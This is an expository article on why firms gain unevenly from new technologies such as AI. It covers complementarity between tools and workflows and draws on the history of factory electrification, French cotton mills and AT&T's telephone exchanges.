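# Organizational structure and which firms turn AI capability into output

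## Why the same technology pays in one firm and not in another

Organizational structure is the arrangement of work inside a firm: what jobs there are, how work passes between them, who decides and who reports to whom. Economists who study productivity are interested in it because firms that buy the same technology often get very different amounts of output from it. One explanation is that a firm can gain a great deal from a major new technology if it also reorganizes, which means changing its layout, jobs, decision rights or workflows, but gains little and may even lose if it installs the technology and changes nothing else. This is called the reorganization explanation.

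Economists worked the idea out for electric motors and computers, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made it topical again. In *From assistance to execution* (2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported that the top tenth of its business customers by usage generated 8.3 times as many output tokens (the fragments of words that a model writes) per active user as typical firms did. It is harder to establish whether the heaviest users also produce more goods or services, since a firm can generate more tokens without selling anything more.

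### How far apart firms are

Two measures of productivity recur in this literature. Labor productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. It rises when a firm buys more machinery, even if the firm uses it no better than its rivals do. Total factor productivity, also called multifactor productivity, is output relative to all measured inputs combined (labor, equipment and materials). It is a residual, the part of output that those inputs don't account for, so it includes the effects of management, luck and data errors as well as technology. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, repeat an old description of it as a "measure of our ignorance".

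Productivity varies widely among plants in the same industry, whether measured by output per hour or by total factor productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* (2024) covers 86 US manufacturing industries. In the average industry in 2021, a plant at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour as a plant at the 25th. Part of that gap reflects better equipment and other inputs, and the ratio for total factor productivity, which accounts for those inputs, was about 1.7. Both ratios were somewhat lower in 1987, at about 2.3 and 1.6. Weighting each plant by its hours barely changes the gap in output per hour, so tiny workshops do not account for it. Syverson's *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (2012) reports that, within industries as narrow as saw blade manufacturing, the 90th-percentile plant produced almost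 twice as much as the 10th-percentile plant from the same measured inputs.

These figures do not show that technology, or the way firms use it, causes the spread. The Bureau also measures output by revenue, adjusted for price changes, so a plant that can charge more for similar goods looks more productive. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2017) examines causes more closely, using a survey of 32,000 American plants. Management practices accounted for about a fifth of the productivity spread, twice as much as information technology (IT), but most of the spread was due to neither. Forty percent of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm, so the firm is sometimes too large a unit for studying these differences.

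### Technologies that need new ways of working

The reorganization explanation applies mainly to general purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy, keep improving and lead their users to make further inventions. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these criteria in 1995, and the usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Whether a technology qualifies can be disputed. Jovanovic and Rousseau find the electricity and IT eras similar, but they report that Robert Gordon thought IT did not measure up to electricity.

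Some of the users' own inventions are gadgets, but many are new ways of organizing work, and these seldom stay within one person's job. *Adoption of New Information and Communications Technologies* gives the example of Uber, which changed how drivers and passengers find each other and changed their incentives by having them rate each other. Software on a single cab driver's phone could not have made these changes.

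Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Beyond Computation*, describe how hard such a change can be even when a company intends it. "MacroMed", their pseudonym for a large maker of medical products, bought computer-integrated machinery so that it could offer more variety. It also abolished piece rates, gave workers authority to schedule the machines and encouraged teamwork. The results fell well short of management's expectations. Well-meaning line workers had kept their old habits. One believed that the way to be productive was never to stop a machine for a product changeover, which had made sense on the old equipment but wasted the new machines' flexibility and piled up half-finished stock. Management eventually moved the machines to a new site with young, handpicked employees who knew little of the old practices. Productivity rose so much that management had the factory windows painted black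 to keep competitors from looking in.

Competitors could buy machines like MacroMed's but not its organization capital, the lasting, firm-specific knowledge of how to produce that resides in a firm's routines and practices. As with other capital, a firm spends money and time building it and gets output from it for years, but it rarely appears on a balance sheet. Brynjolfsson and Hitt thought that conventional figures might understate the total capital associated with computers, including such intangible assets, by a factor of five or more, though they warned that a precise number was hard to give. MacroMed is only one case, and its new site had both new practices and new people whom management had carefully chosen, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

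### Complementarity, with an example

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave the idea its standard theory. They first applied it to the move from mass production to flexible factories, in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990), and later set it out in general terms in *Complementarities and Systems* (1994). Two changes are complementary when each is worth more if the other is also made. Call the changes A and B, and write f(A, B) for output, with 1 for a change that the firm has made and 0 for one that it has not. Then A and B are complementary if

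f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) > f(1, 0) − f(0, 0).

The left side is the gain from A in a firm that already has B, and the right side is the gain from A in a firm without B. (Milgrom and Roberts also allow the two to be equal.) The relation is symmetric, so if B raises the value of A, then A raises the value of B. The theory does not require that a firm can make changes gradually, so it suits organizational choices such as whether to pay piece rates.

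Suppose that A is a new software tool and B a new workflow built around it. The numbers are invented.

| Output | Old workflow | New workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 100 | 97 |
| With the tool | 98 | 130 |

The tool alone leaves the firm 2 worse off, perhaps because staff spend time feeding and checking it while finished work still waits in the same queue. The workflow alone leaves the firm 3 worse off, because it requires quick handovers that people cannot manage by hand. Together they produce a gain of 30, so the tool adds 33 when the new workflow is in place, and the workflow adds 32 when the tool is in place. A firm that tried each change separately and added the results would expect a loss of 5 from making both.

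A cautious manager might try one change at a time. The manager buys the tool, sees output fall to 98 and cancels the contract. A year later the manager tries the new workflow, sees output fall to 97 and goes back to the old one. Each decision is correct on the evidence, and the firm stays at 100. That output is a local maximum because either change alone lowers it, although both together would raise it. Milgrom and Roberts point out that changing many things at once is difficult, so firms tend to reform piece by piece, and they may give up because performance gets worse before the last piece is in place.

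With the same four numbers, the payoff is both uneven and late. If one adopter in ten has also reorganized, adopters' output ranges from 98 to 130 and averages 101.2, so a comparison with firms that have bought nothing will show a gain of about 1 percent. Once half of the adopters have reorganized, their average output is 114, even though the tool is the same.

This logic holds even when neither change does harm by itself, as long as the gains are larger together. Raffaella Sadun, an economist at Harvard Business School, describes a milder case in IESE Insight's *How to put AI to work in your organization* (2026). A large bank automated routine tasks in its branches, promised not to lay anyone off and asked staff to use the free time for more demanding work such as loans. The automation raised productivity, but the staff, especially those with long service, kept doing the easy tasks, so the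 bank missed the further gain from moving them to more demanding work.

The manager in the example knows what the new workflow is, but a real firm has to find it. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, summarizing a 2026 experiment with startups, notes that two firms with identical tools, training and budgets can get very different returns if one searches more broadly for places to use the tools. The table also ignores the cost of making each change. According to *Optimal Adoption of Complementary Technologies* (2000), when every upgrade carries a fixed cost, a firm may do best to make two strongly complementary upgrades at different dates. A firm at 98 may therefore be partway through a sensible plan.

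### Rival explanations

The 130 in the table is an assumption, and other explanations can account for a disappointing or uneven payoff without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reviewed several when an earlier gap between AI's progress and productivity puzzled economists. Machine learning was improving fast, but American labor productivity had grown by only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, compared with 2.8 percent from 1995 to 2004.

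Perhaps the technology was not good enough yet, or cost too much. Hopes for new technologies have often failed. Nuclear power, for example, never became too cheap to meter. Cost is a current concern with AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in the first four months of the year, and that at some companies computing fees were rising far faster than output. A firm in that position may well have higher labor productivity and still be worse off, because output per hour does not account for computing costs.

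Mismeasurement is another possible explanation for the productivity slowdown. People spend many hours on smartphones and social networks that cost them little, and national accounts, which record what people pay, miss most of the benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubted that this explained much of the slowdown, because several studies with different data and methods had found that it was not the main cause, and because statisticians had missed such benefits in earlier decades too. Inputs can also be mismeasured. The hours that staff spend redesigning their work count as a cost at once, while the organization capital they build goes unrecorded. This is one source of the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips before it rises. Because this error results from reorganization, it is not a rival explanation.

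A firm's gain from AI may also come at another firm's expense. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that this was true of much of the gain from two of the most profitable early uses of AI, online ad targeting and automated trading. This would leave national productivity flat even if individual firms did very well.

Selection is the most troublesome rival explanation in comparisons between firms. Well-run firms may adopt new technology sooner, reorganize more readily and produce more, all because they are well run. Firms with both the tool and the new workflow would then be far ahead, but an economist would be wrong to credit the combination. Alex Imas shows the same problem among individuals in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (2026). In controlled studies, where everyone has to use AI, less experienced workers gain the most. But when people choose for themselves, use is concentrated among higher-skilled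 and higher-paid workers, who would differ from the rest even without AI.

### Evidence that could separate them

Much of the evidence fits several of these explanations at once. People Matters, a trade publication, reported on a 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, in which 89 percent of firms saw no measurable effect of AI on labor productivity over the previous three years. A weak tool would produce that result, but so would a strong tool in firms that had not reorganized, since few executives would notice a move from 100 to 98. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate survey of 734 executives, in which adoption was widespread but shallow at most firms and consisted mostly of subscriptions. This somewhat favors the reorganization explanation, though executives who had tried the tools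 and thought little of them might also have stopped at a subscription.

The quality and price of a technology better explain why its payoff comes late than why it varies between firms. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) starts from the observation that IT was sold around the world at broadly similar prices, yet American firms got more from it than European ones. If the technology alone determined returns, they would rise for all adopters as it improved, whether or not they had changed anything else. If the problem is mismeasurement, counts of physical output, such as parcels delivered or claims settled, should show a gain where revenue figures do not.

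Economists have two main tools for dealing with selection. The first is an instrumental variable, an outside factor that affects the outcome only by shifting adoption. Researchers can compare firms that the factor pushed toward the technology with firms that it did not, and so estimate the technology's effect separately from the quality of the firms that would have chosen it anyway. The second is a randomized experiment, in which researchers assign the technology or training to firms by lottery. This makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference in output, beyond what chance would produce, is the effect of the technology or training.

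Both methods measure only the effects of the changes that the researcher chooses to study. If a lottery gave the tool alone to firms like the one in the table, they would average 98, against 100 for firms without it. The researcher would rightly conclude that the tool does not help firms as they stand, but would not discover that both changes together yield 130. To find that, some firms must get both changes, and ideally others must get each change singly. Outside experiments, those single-change firms are scarce. If sensible firms make both changes or neither, nobody observes the 98 or 97 that one change alone would yield. Peter Klein (2007), in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities*, writes that Susan Athey and Scott Stern took on this difficulty of estimating the effect of any one practice when practices come in clusters.

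Economists use large data sets to test for an interaction between IT and organization. Bloom and colleagues let the effect of IT on output depend on a term σO, where O measures a firm's management practices. If σ is above zero, the same computers yield more in firms with higher O. They also used takeovers to check for selection. British establishments got more out of their IT after American multinationals bought them, but not after other multinationals did. The comparison follows the same establishments before and after takeover, so their permanent advantages cannot explain the change. The American buyers might still have picked establishments that were about to improve, although it is not obvious why only they would have been able to do so.

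In *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020) compare early nineteenth-century French manufacturing industries that had to reorganize to use a new technology with those that could fit one into their existing plants. They also test whether the difficulty lay in learning to run the new machines or in learning to organize work around them. The plants that had used the machines longest should be ahead if the difficulty was running them, while the newest plants should be ahead if it was organizing the work, because their founders could copy a layout that others had reached by trial and error.

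## Electric power in American factories, 1880 to 1930

Economists who argue that a new technology raises productivity only after firms reorganize often cite the electric motor. American manufacturers began using motors in the 1880s, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The usual explanation is that factory owners needed much of that time to redesign their plants. A newer explanation is that most of the delay occurred because electricity was expensive or unavailable in much of the country for decades.

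### How power reached the machines

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the change inside the factory, largely from the reports of engineers who took part in it. A steam-powered factory usually had a single engine, which turned the line shafts, iron or steel rods about 3 inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys passed the motion to shorter rods, called countershafts, and from there down to the machines. Other belts ran through holes in the ceiling to the floors above. To start a machine, an operator pulled a lever that shifted its belt onto a driving pulley. The shafts turned from morning until night, even if only a few machines were working.

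Machines had to stand in parallel rows because of the shafts, whatever order the work followed. A broken shaft could stop production in a whole room, and a broken engine could stop it in the whole factory. Fire could spread through the belt holes, and the overhead belts blocked light and kept greasy dust in the air.

Reliable electric motors of more than one horsepower came onto the market in 1885. The first factories to use them put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept all the shafts and belts, much as the manager in the earlier example bought a new tool and kept the old workflow. This arrangement was known as electric line shaft drive. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill now drew its power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the floor where people worked. Devine notes that owners did not think of this as a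 half measure. They already had the shafts and knew their faults, and they needed to replace only the engine.

In 1891 an engineer, H. C. Spaulding, recommended dividing the machines into groups and giving each group its own motor and a short line shaft, an arrangement that became known as group drive. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, soon had 43 motors spread over some 40 shops. A firm could now shut down a department that had no work, or run one department at night, without turning every shaft in the building. A broken shaft stopped only one group of machines. Departments could also face in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to reach with belts. Many owners also paid lower fire insurance premiums because their walls and floors no longer needed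 holes for shafts and belts.

Unit drive went further and gave each machine its own motor. Without shafts, a firm could arrange its machines in the order of the work and move one without disturbing the others, and a motor failure stopped only one machine. Overhead cranes could travel anywhere in the plant, and a growing firm could add a building without rehanging shafts. The Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without adding floor space. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter and cheaper. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that unit drive suited single-story factories with machines in a line, where materials moved faster and with fewer interruptions.

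Energy savings were small by comparison. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so the saving came to less than 1 percent of total cost. Francis Crocker, a Columbia University professor who collected manufacturers' reports, said in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those figures were the manufacturers' own estimates, and owners disappointed by their motors may have been less likely to report. Still, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

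Unit drive nevertheless spread slowly. It needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, while a group's motor had to meet only the average load plus a margin. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their range. As late as 1926 an engineer at General Electric thought it difficult to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all of a plant's operating conditions. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which system factories used. Devine uses the debates among engineers, the design of machine tools and the late arrival of cheap power from utilities to infer that unit drive became the usual form of electric drive only after the First World War. The date of the most important reorganization is therefore much less certain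 than the date when factories adopted electric motors.

### A lag of forty years

Devine's tables give the share of motors in the power that drove factory machinery, along with productivity indexes that start at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric motors, share of drive capacity | Output per man-hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
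| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Output per man-hour grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and by an average of 3.1 percent a year from 1919 to 1953. The change was sudden. Growth calculated from the index was about 5.6 percent a year in the 1920s and only about 2.1 percent from 1929 to 1953. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years before it began to rise. Between 1919 and 1929 manufacturers raised output by 64 percent with about 8 percent more capital and 5 percent fewer hours of work.

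The economic historian Paul David used this timing in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers, then spreading quickly, had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but productivity growth leapt only in the 1920s, a lag that History News Network, summarizing David's research, puts at four decades. David argued that a motor turning the old shafts saved only a little coal, and that the larger gains required a plant without shafts. Owners whose steam-age plants still worked had little reason to scrap them, so many added motors to their old equipment, which limited what the motors could do. The full benefit came only when firms built new factories in large numbers in the 1920s.

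David and Wright show that the productivity surge of the 1920s was broad. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year that decade, after about three decades of growth below 1 percent a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause, because a series of separate inventions would have raised growth in only a few industries. Output per unit of capital also rose in 15 of 17 groups, and it rose more in the industries that had electrified more of their power.

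A technology that every industry used would produce this pattern, but so would a large change in the labor market, and one occurred in the same period. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages, adjusted for the general price level, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before. Employers therefore had a strong reason to save labor and hire more selectively. David and Wright regard the surge as the joint result of electrification and expensive labor, and they also give weight to the fall in electricity prices after 1914. So even the leading proponents of the lag do not attribute all of it to the difficulty of redesigning factories.

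Jerome (1934), in *Mechanization in Industry*, surveyed several hundred plants and other operations, mainly factories, which reported 757 labor-saving changes since 1920. Of these, 282 improved the handling of materials. One would expect savings there if machines were now arranged in the order of the work, although David and Wright point out that automated handling did not always depend on electricity.

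The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* suggests that owners may also have struggled to think through a factory in which everything had to adapt to the new technology. This may well be true of many owners, but the idea was available early. Spaulding had published the case for group drive by 1891, and a few manufacturers were giving each machine its own motor before 1900.

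### Britain

Britain got its power grid later than the United States, so it offers a rough test of how much the supply of electricity mattered. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. According to David and Wright, total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 0.6 percent a year from 1873 to 1913 and by 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, with faster growth after 1929. Output per unit of capital rose in every group of manufacturing industries. By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as fully electrified as American ones.

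The British surge thus came later, as the grid did, and British industry caught up quickly once it had the power. David and Wright argue that, as a follower, Britain could adopt a well-developed system without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. That would explain the speed if learning how to reorganize had been the slow part in America. But British firms may instead have been ready all along and waiting for cheap electricity, and we can't tell from the comparison which explanation is right.

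Britain's gains were also much smaller, even in its best years, than the 5 percent that American manufacturing achieved in the 1920s. David and Wright point to American managers' long experience of high wages and to the supply of high school graduates who could read instructions and adapt to changing routines. In Britain, apprenticeship was declining and nothing comparable had replaced it. But British manufacturers had also lost export markets and faced an overvalued pound in the 1920s, so their smaller gains are weak evidence about organization.

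### Counties near hydropower

The most serious challenge to the forty-year lag comes from a working paper by Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020, revised 2024). *Powering Up Productivity* examines what happened in places where electricity was cheap from the start. Hydroelectric plants produced power much more cheaply than most alternatives, but early utilities could not send power far at a reasonable cost. A factory near one of these plants could therefore buy cheap electricity years before a similar factory elsewhere.

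A simple comparison of counties near hydropower with other counties would mislead, since a river that suits a dam may also suit trade. Fiszbein and colleagues therefore add a comparison between industries. For each industry in each county they estimate

growth in output per worker since 1890 = γ × (energy intensity × nearness) + industry effect + county effect + error.

Energy intensity is the industry's national horsepower per unit of output in 1890, before motors had spread. Nearness is 1 if a hydroelectric plant was within 70 kilometers of the county's center and 0 otherwise. The coefficient of interest is γ.

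Ice making, for example, used a great deal of power. One can measure how much faster output per worker grew in ice making than in an industry that needed little power in a county near a dam, then subtract the same difference for a county far from any dam. This removes the effects of a general boom in the first county, which would have sped up growth in both of its industries, and of a better method adopted by ice makers everywhere, which would have improved ice making in both counties. The result is the extra gain for industries that needed much power in places where it was cheap.

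That extra gain was about 4 percent by 1900 and 10 to 11 percent by 1920, and stayed near that level until 1940. The figures compare an industry at the 75th percentile of energy intensity with one at the 25th. They don't measure the full effect of electrifying a factory, because industries that needed little power also bought motors, and distant factories could generate their own electricity. In 1880, before electricity could have mattered, the favored industries had no lead in the favored counties, which supports the view that electricity caused their later lead.

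When Fiszbein and colleagues compare only industries and ignore location, they find a long lag much like the one earlier researchers found, with no clear gain until 1930. A national figure for an industry averages the factories that had cheap power with the larger number that did not, which dilutes the gain. Averaging also diluted the gain in the earlier example of software adopters, but the firms without a gain in that case had failed to reorganize, while these factories lacked affordable electricity.

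The result for 1900 is less secure than the one for 1920. The main measure of nearness to hydroelectric plants uses a map of plants in 1912, some of which may not have been running in 1900. When Fiszbein and colleagues use only the plants that existed in 1900, the estimates become much noisier, though a gain still appears by 1920. Motors also supplied less than 5 percent of drive capacity in 1899, which makes a large effect that early unlikely. But even a gain by 1920 came before the national surge.

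Fiszbein and colleagues find that work also changed quickly. Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, the favored industries had more capital per worker, fewer craftsmen and more low-skilled production workers. By 1910 they also employed people in a wider range of occupations. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was expensive or unavailable electricity, not the need to reorganize. However, the censuses they use do not record how a factory was laid out, and a plant could change its mix of jobs while keeping its shafts. The occupational figures also begin only in 1900, so they cannot be compared with the period before electrification. The evidence counts against the claim that reorganization had to take decades, but it does not show that firms could have had the same gains without reorganizing, since the favored industries had both cheap power and changed jobs.

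The effects also depended on how large firms had been in 1890. Where firms were already large, output per worker rose early and the number of firms fell, while output and employment grew less than elsewhere. Where firms were small, output and employment grew strongly and the number of firms rose, but output per worker showed no clear gain until 1940. Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that large firms faced less competition and used lower costs to widen their margins, while small ones cut prices and expanded. Their data measure the value of output, not its quantity, so price differences could account for part of the measured difference in productivity.

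### North Carolina's cotton mills

*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron 2025) gives more direct evidence than county averages of what happened when a factory switched to electricity. It uses reports that North Carolina collected from 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, when the share of mills using electricity rose from 5 percent to 83 percent. Damron compares the change in each mill after it switched with the change over the same years in mills that did not switch. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10 percent and total factor productivity by about 9 percent. Lasting differences between good and bad mills cannot explain these gains, and mills that were already more productive did not electrify sooner. Some of the gain could still come from other improvements made at the same time, for example by a new manager who also bought the motors.

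Damron infers the source of the gain by elimination. Electrified mills had more horsepower and more spindles per worker, but these explain little of the gain, because total factor productivity, which allows for both, rose almost as much as output per worker. The mills did not become more likely to run a night shift, and the value of their output per pound of cotton did not clearly change. Damron concludes that they must have rearranged their machines so that work flowed better, though the reports do not describe the layout of any mill.

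The mills that only partly converted provide better evidence. Mills run entirely on electricity produced about 10 percent more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water were only about 1 percent ahead, too little to distinguish from no difference. This is what the reorganization explanation predicts if the partly electric mills had kept their shafts. But here Damron compares different mills in the same year rather than the same mill over time, so other differences could be responsible, and fully electric mills may have been newer.

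New mills adopted electricity sooner than old ones, and after 1915 the great majority used it from the start. Of the 136 mills that opened after 1919, 19 did not use electricity. Three of those had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electrified. An old plant therefore held back some owners, and a lack of supply apparently held back others. The region's late start also helped, and by 1929 North Carolina's cotton mills bought 77 percent of their power as electricity, compared with 41 percent in Massachusetts, where the industry was much older.

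In the state's other industries, factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electrified than those more than 70 kilometers away. Factories 30 to 70 kilometers away were no more likely to have done so than the most distant group. Corporations were more likely to use electricity than partnerships or sole owners, mainly because they were in different industries and had more capital.

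### Cheap power or new layouts

Nobody has worked out how much of the forty years each of the two causes explains, and any estimate would be rough. Until about 1914, the supply of power looks like the larger cause. In 1909, factories still generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves, which suited large firms and those beside a river. By 1919, utilities supplied the electricity for 57 percent of motor capacity. Factories that had cheap power early also benefited early, which would be hard to explain if every owner had needed decades to learn how to use a motor.

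Electricity supply is a much less convincing explanation for the 1920s. The advantage that Fiszbein and colleagues measure stopped growing in 1920, just as output per man-hour began to climb across the country. Productivity rose both near the dams and far from them, so comparing the two cannot identify what caused the surge. Cheaper electricity could have encouraged firms everywhere to build new plants, but lower power bills alone could not have had much effect because power was such a small part of total cost.

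Installing more electric motors did not add much by itself either. Motors' share of drive capacity rose by about 25 percentage points in the 1920s. If every plant behind that increase had gained 10 percent, as the cotton mills Damron studied did, average output per hour would have risen by about 2.5 percent, but it actually rose by 72 percent. The rest must have come from plants that already had motors and now rearranged their floors, from employers' response to higher wages, and from other new methods such as the moving assembly line. Damron cites studies that credit electrification with between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity. If they are right, most of that contribution came from what firms did with motors beyond installing them.

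Reorganization therefore probably accounts for about a decade of the delay and a larger share of the eventual gain. Firms seem to have spent much of that decade waiting for old plants to wear out, since those that built from scratch could adopt the new layout at once. Devine mentions one old plant, a shoe factory in Maine, that was still using an electric motor to turn its line shafts in 1962.

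## Cotton mills and telephone exchanges

American records of electrification rarely describe how factories were laid out, so economists have mostly had to infer reorganization from its effects. The evidence is better for cotton spinning in early nineteenth-century France, because historians have recorded the dimensions of some mills. It is also better for the telephone exchanges of AT&T, which dominated American telephone service for most of the twentieth century, because the company's archives describe what it had to change when machines replaced its operators.

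### Spinning moves into the mill

Until the late eighteenth century, women spun most cotton yarn at home, one thread at a time, on a simple wheel. In the 1760s and 1770s, British inventors developed three machines that spun many threads at once: the spinning jenny, the water frame and the mule. Juhász and colleagues cite an estimate that even the first jenny tripled a worker's output. Most of the machines ran on water power, and they were costly and complex enough that owners wanted to supervise the people who used them, so spinning moved into mills.

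Britain banned the export of the machines, but French workshops built them from British blueprints, and people throughout France knew of them by 1806. Nobody yet knew the best way to arrange a mill. Cotton had to pass through a series of machines without interruption, often on several floors, with power reaching every one of them. The building had to be wide enough for one worker to tend two mules set back to back, and strong enough to withstand the vibration. It also needed plenty of daylight, because cotton dust caught fire easily, which made gas lamps dangerous.

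Mill owners also had to find a new way to pay workers. Merchants had paid home spinners by the piece, but in a mill each person's output depended on everyone else's. Some owners paid whole teams, and others hired entire families and paid each family as a unit. British mills settled on a standard pay system and layout only around 1830, so the French had no finished model to copy. Most French owners also lacked relevant experience. In a sample of 148 from 1785 to 1815, more than 60 percent were traders, bankers or commercial employees.

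### Three industries, surveyed twice

Juhász and colleagues collected plant records from French government surveys of paper milling in 1794 (520 plants), cotton spinning in 1806 (340) and iron and steel making in 1811 (470). They compared these with the country's first manufacturing census, of 1839 to 1847. Because hand spinners worked at home, every mill in the cotton survey used the new machines. This makes the new technology's productivity unusually easy to measure, since most firms that adopt a technology keep using the old one alongside it, and their productivity reflects both.

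Paper mills and ironworks serve as a comparison because they had gathered their workers in plants for centuries. They also adopted important new technology in this period, but it fitted into their existing plants. Papermakers bought a machine that formed paper in continuous rolls, and typically rebuilt only the parts of the mill that housed it. Ironmakers switched from charcoal to coal, and had to modify or replace their furnaces but not rearrange the work. War, politics and better transport affected all three industries, so these factors are less likely to explain a pattern found only in cotton.

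Output per worker in cotton spinning rose by about 128 percent between 1806 and 1840, after the mills had already mechanized. It rose by about 98 percent in metallurgy and 39 percent in paper milling. Measured as differences in logarithms, which understate large increases, the rises were 82, 68 and 33 percent. The periods differ in length, and growth per year was almost the same in cotton as in metallurgy. Cotton stands out because of where in the industry the growth occurred.

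| Industry | Average growth per year | At the 10th percentile | At the 90th percentile | Plants that survived to 1840 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning | 2.4% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 5% |
| Metallurgy | 2.4% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 38% |
| Paper milling | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 12% |

In 1806 a cotton mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th. By 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2, because output per worker had almost quadrupled at the 10th percentile but had risen by only about 40 percent at the 90th. In the other two industries, weak and strong plants improved at more similar rates.

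The weak cotton mills had mostly closed, and enough better ones had opened to raise the total from 340 to 528. The survival rate of 5 percent is probably too low, because Juhász and colleagues could match a plant across the two dates only by its owner's name or, if it was the only one of its kind in its commune (the smallest French administrative district), by its location. Most cotton mills shared a commune with others, so a mill that had changed hands would usually count as closed. A fairer comparison uses only plants that were the only ones of their kind in their commune. Of these, 13 percent survived in cotton, 25 percent in paper and 53 percent in metallurgy. Cotton still had the lowest rate, even though the paper mills had to survive twelve years longer.

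Juhász and colleagues explain the many very weak mills with a model in which the owner of each new mill makes several choices, such as its floor plan, power supply and way of managing workers, with little idea of what works. The choices are complementary, so one bad choice reduces the value of all the good ones. A mill with excellent machines and a poor floor plan ends up near the bottom of the industry. As owners learn what works, the weakest mills move closer to the best, whose owners chose well from the start and have less to gain.

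### Floors, floor plans and the age of mills

The buildings provide some direct evidence of this trial and error. Juhász and colleagues had the dimensions of 59 mills and founding dates for 58, half before 1820 and half after. They measured how square each building was by dividing its shorter side by its longer one. Before 1820 the designs look almost random. Mills had up to seven stories, and their squareness ranged from 0.1, a long thin strip, to 1, a square. After 1820 most had about three stories and were about twice as long as they were wide.

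Mill designs seem to have converged on what worked better, not just on what was fashionable. The mills most likely to survive until the 1840s had between three and four floors and a squareness of about 0.5. The sample is small and probably contains too many large, successful mills, since their records were more likely to survive. It also lacks output figures, so it cannot show directly that a better floor plan raised productivity.

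In 1806, cotton mills founded within about the previous three years were about 78 percent more productive than older mills (58 log points). If owners had mainly been learning to run the machines, the oldest mills should have been the most productive. Newer mills tended to have newer machines, but their lead changed little when Juhász and colleagues allowed for the type of machine, the number of spindles per worker or the size of the workforce. By 1840, when good layouts were widely known, younger mills no longer had an advantage. Young ironworks had no advantage at either date.

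The high rate of closure supports the same conclusion. An owner who was running a machine badly could correct the mistake in the same building, but altering an unsuitable building was expensive. American factory owners with steam-age plants later faced much the same problem when they considered giving each machine its own motor.

Knowledge also seems to have spread between neighboring mills. In 1806 a cotton mill tended to be more productive the closer it was to a mill in the top tenth, even within the same département (an administrative district). By 1840 this relationship was less than a fifth as strong, and it was weak in the other industries throughout. Engineers carried some of the knowledge. An owner in Toulouse recruited English engineers to build a mill, and after they finished, some went to work for other local owners and a few set up their own mills nearby. These engineers would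 have known about both machines and buildings, so the effect of distance does not show which kind of knowledge mattered more.

Juhász and colleagues test many other explanations. The pattern remains when they drop plants with fewer than ten workers, or when they drop the 76 mills that used the spinning jenny, which could run in a small workshop. It also appears in northern and southern France, although Napoleon's blockade of British trade protected the two regions to different degrees.

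A harder objection is that cotton spinning in mills was a new industry, while papermaking and metallurgy were old. New industries often attract many weak firms that soon fail, even when their work doesn't require an unfamiliar organization. The comparison cannot fully separate the effects of newness and reorganization, because cotton was the only one of the three industries with either. Later founders may also have been more capable, or have had better versions of the same machines. The age of the mills and the changes in their buildings make learning about organization the most likely explanation, but they do not show how much of the rise in productivity it caused.

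### Why one task was hard to automate

Almon Strowger invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919 or convert its last manual exchange until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) investigate the delay in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. The usual obstacles to adopting a technology do not explain it, because AT&T had capital, capable managers and its own equipment manufacturer.

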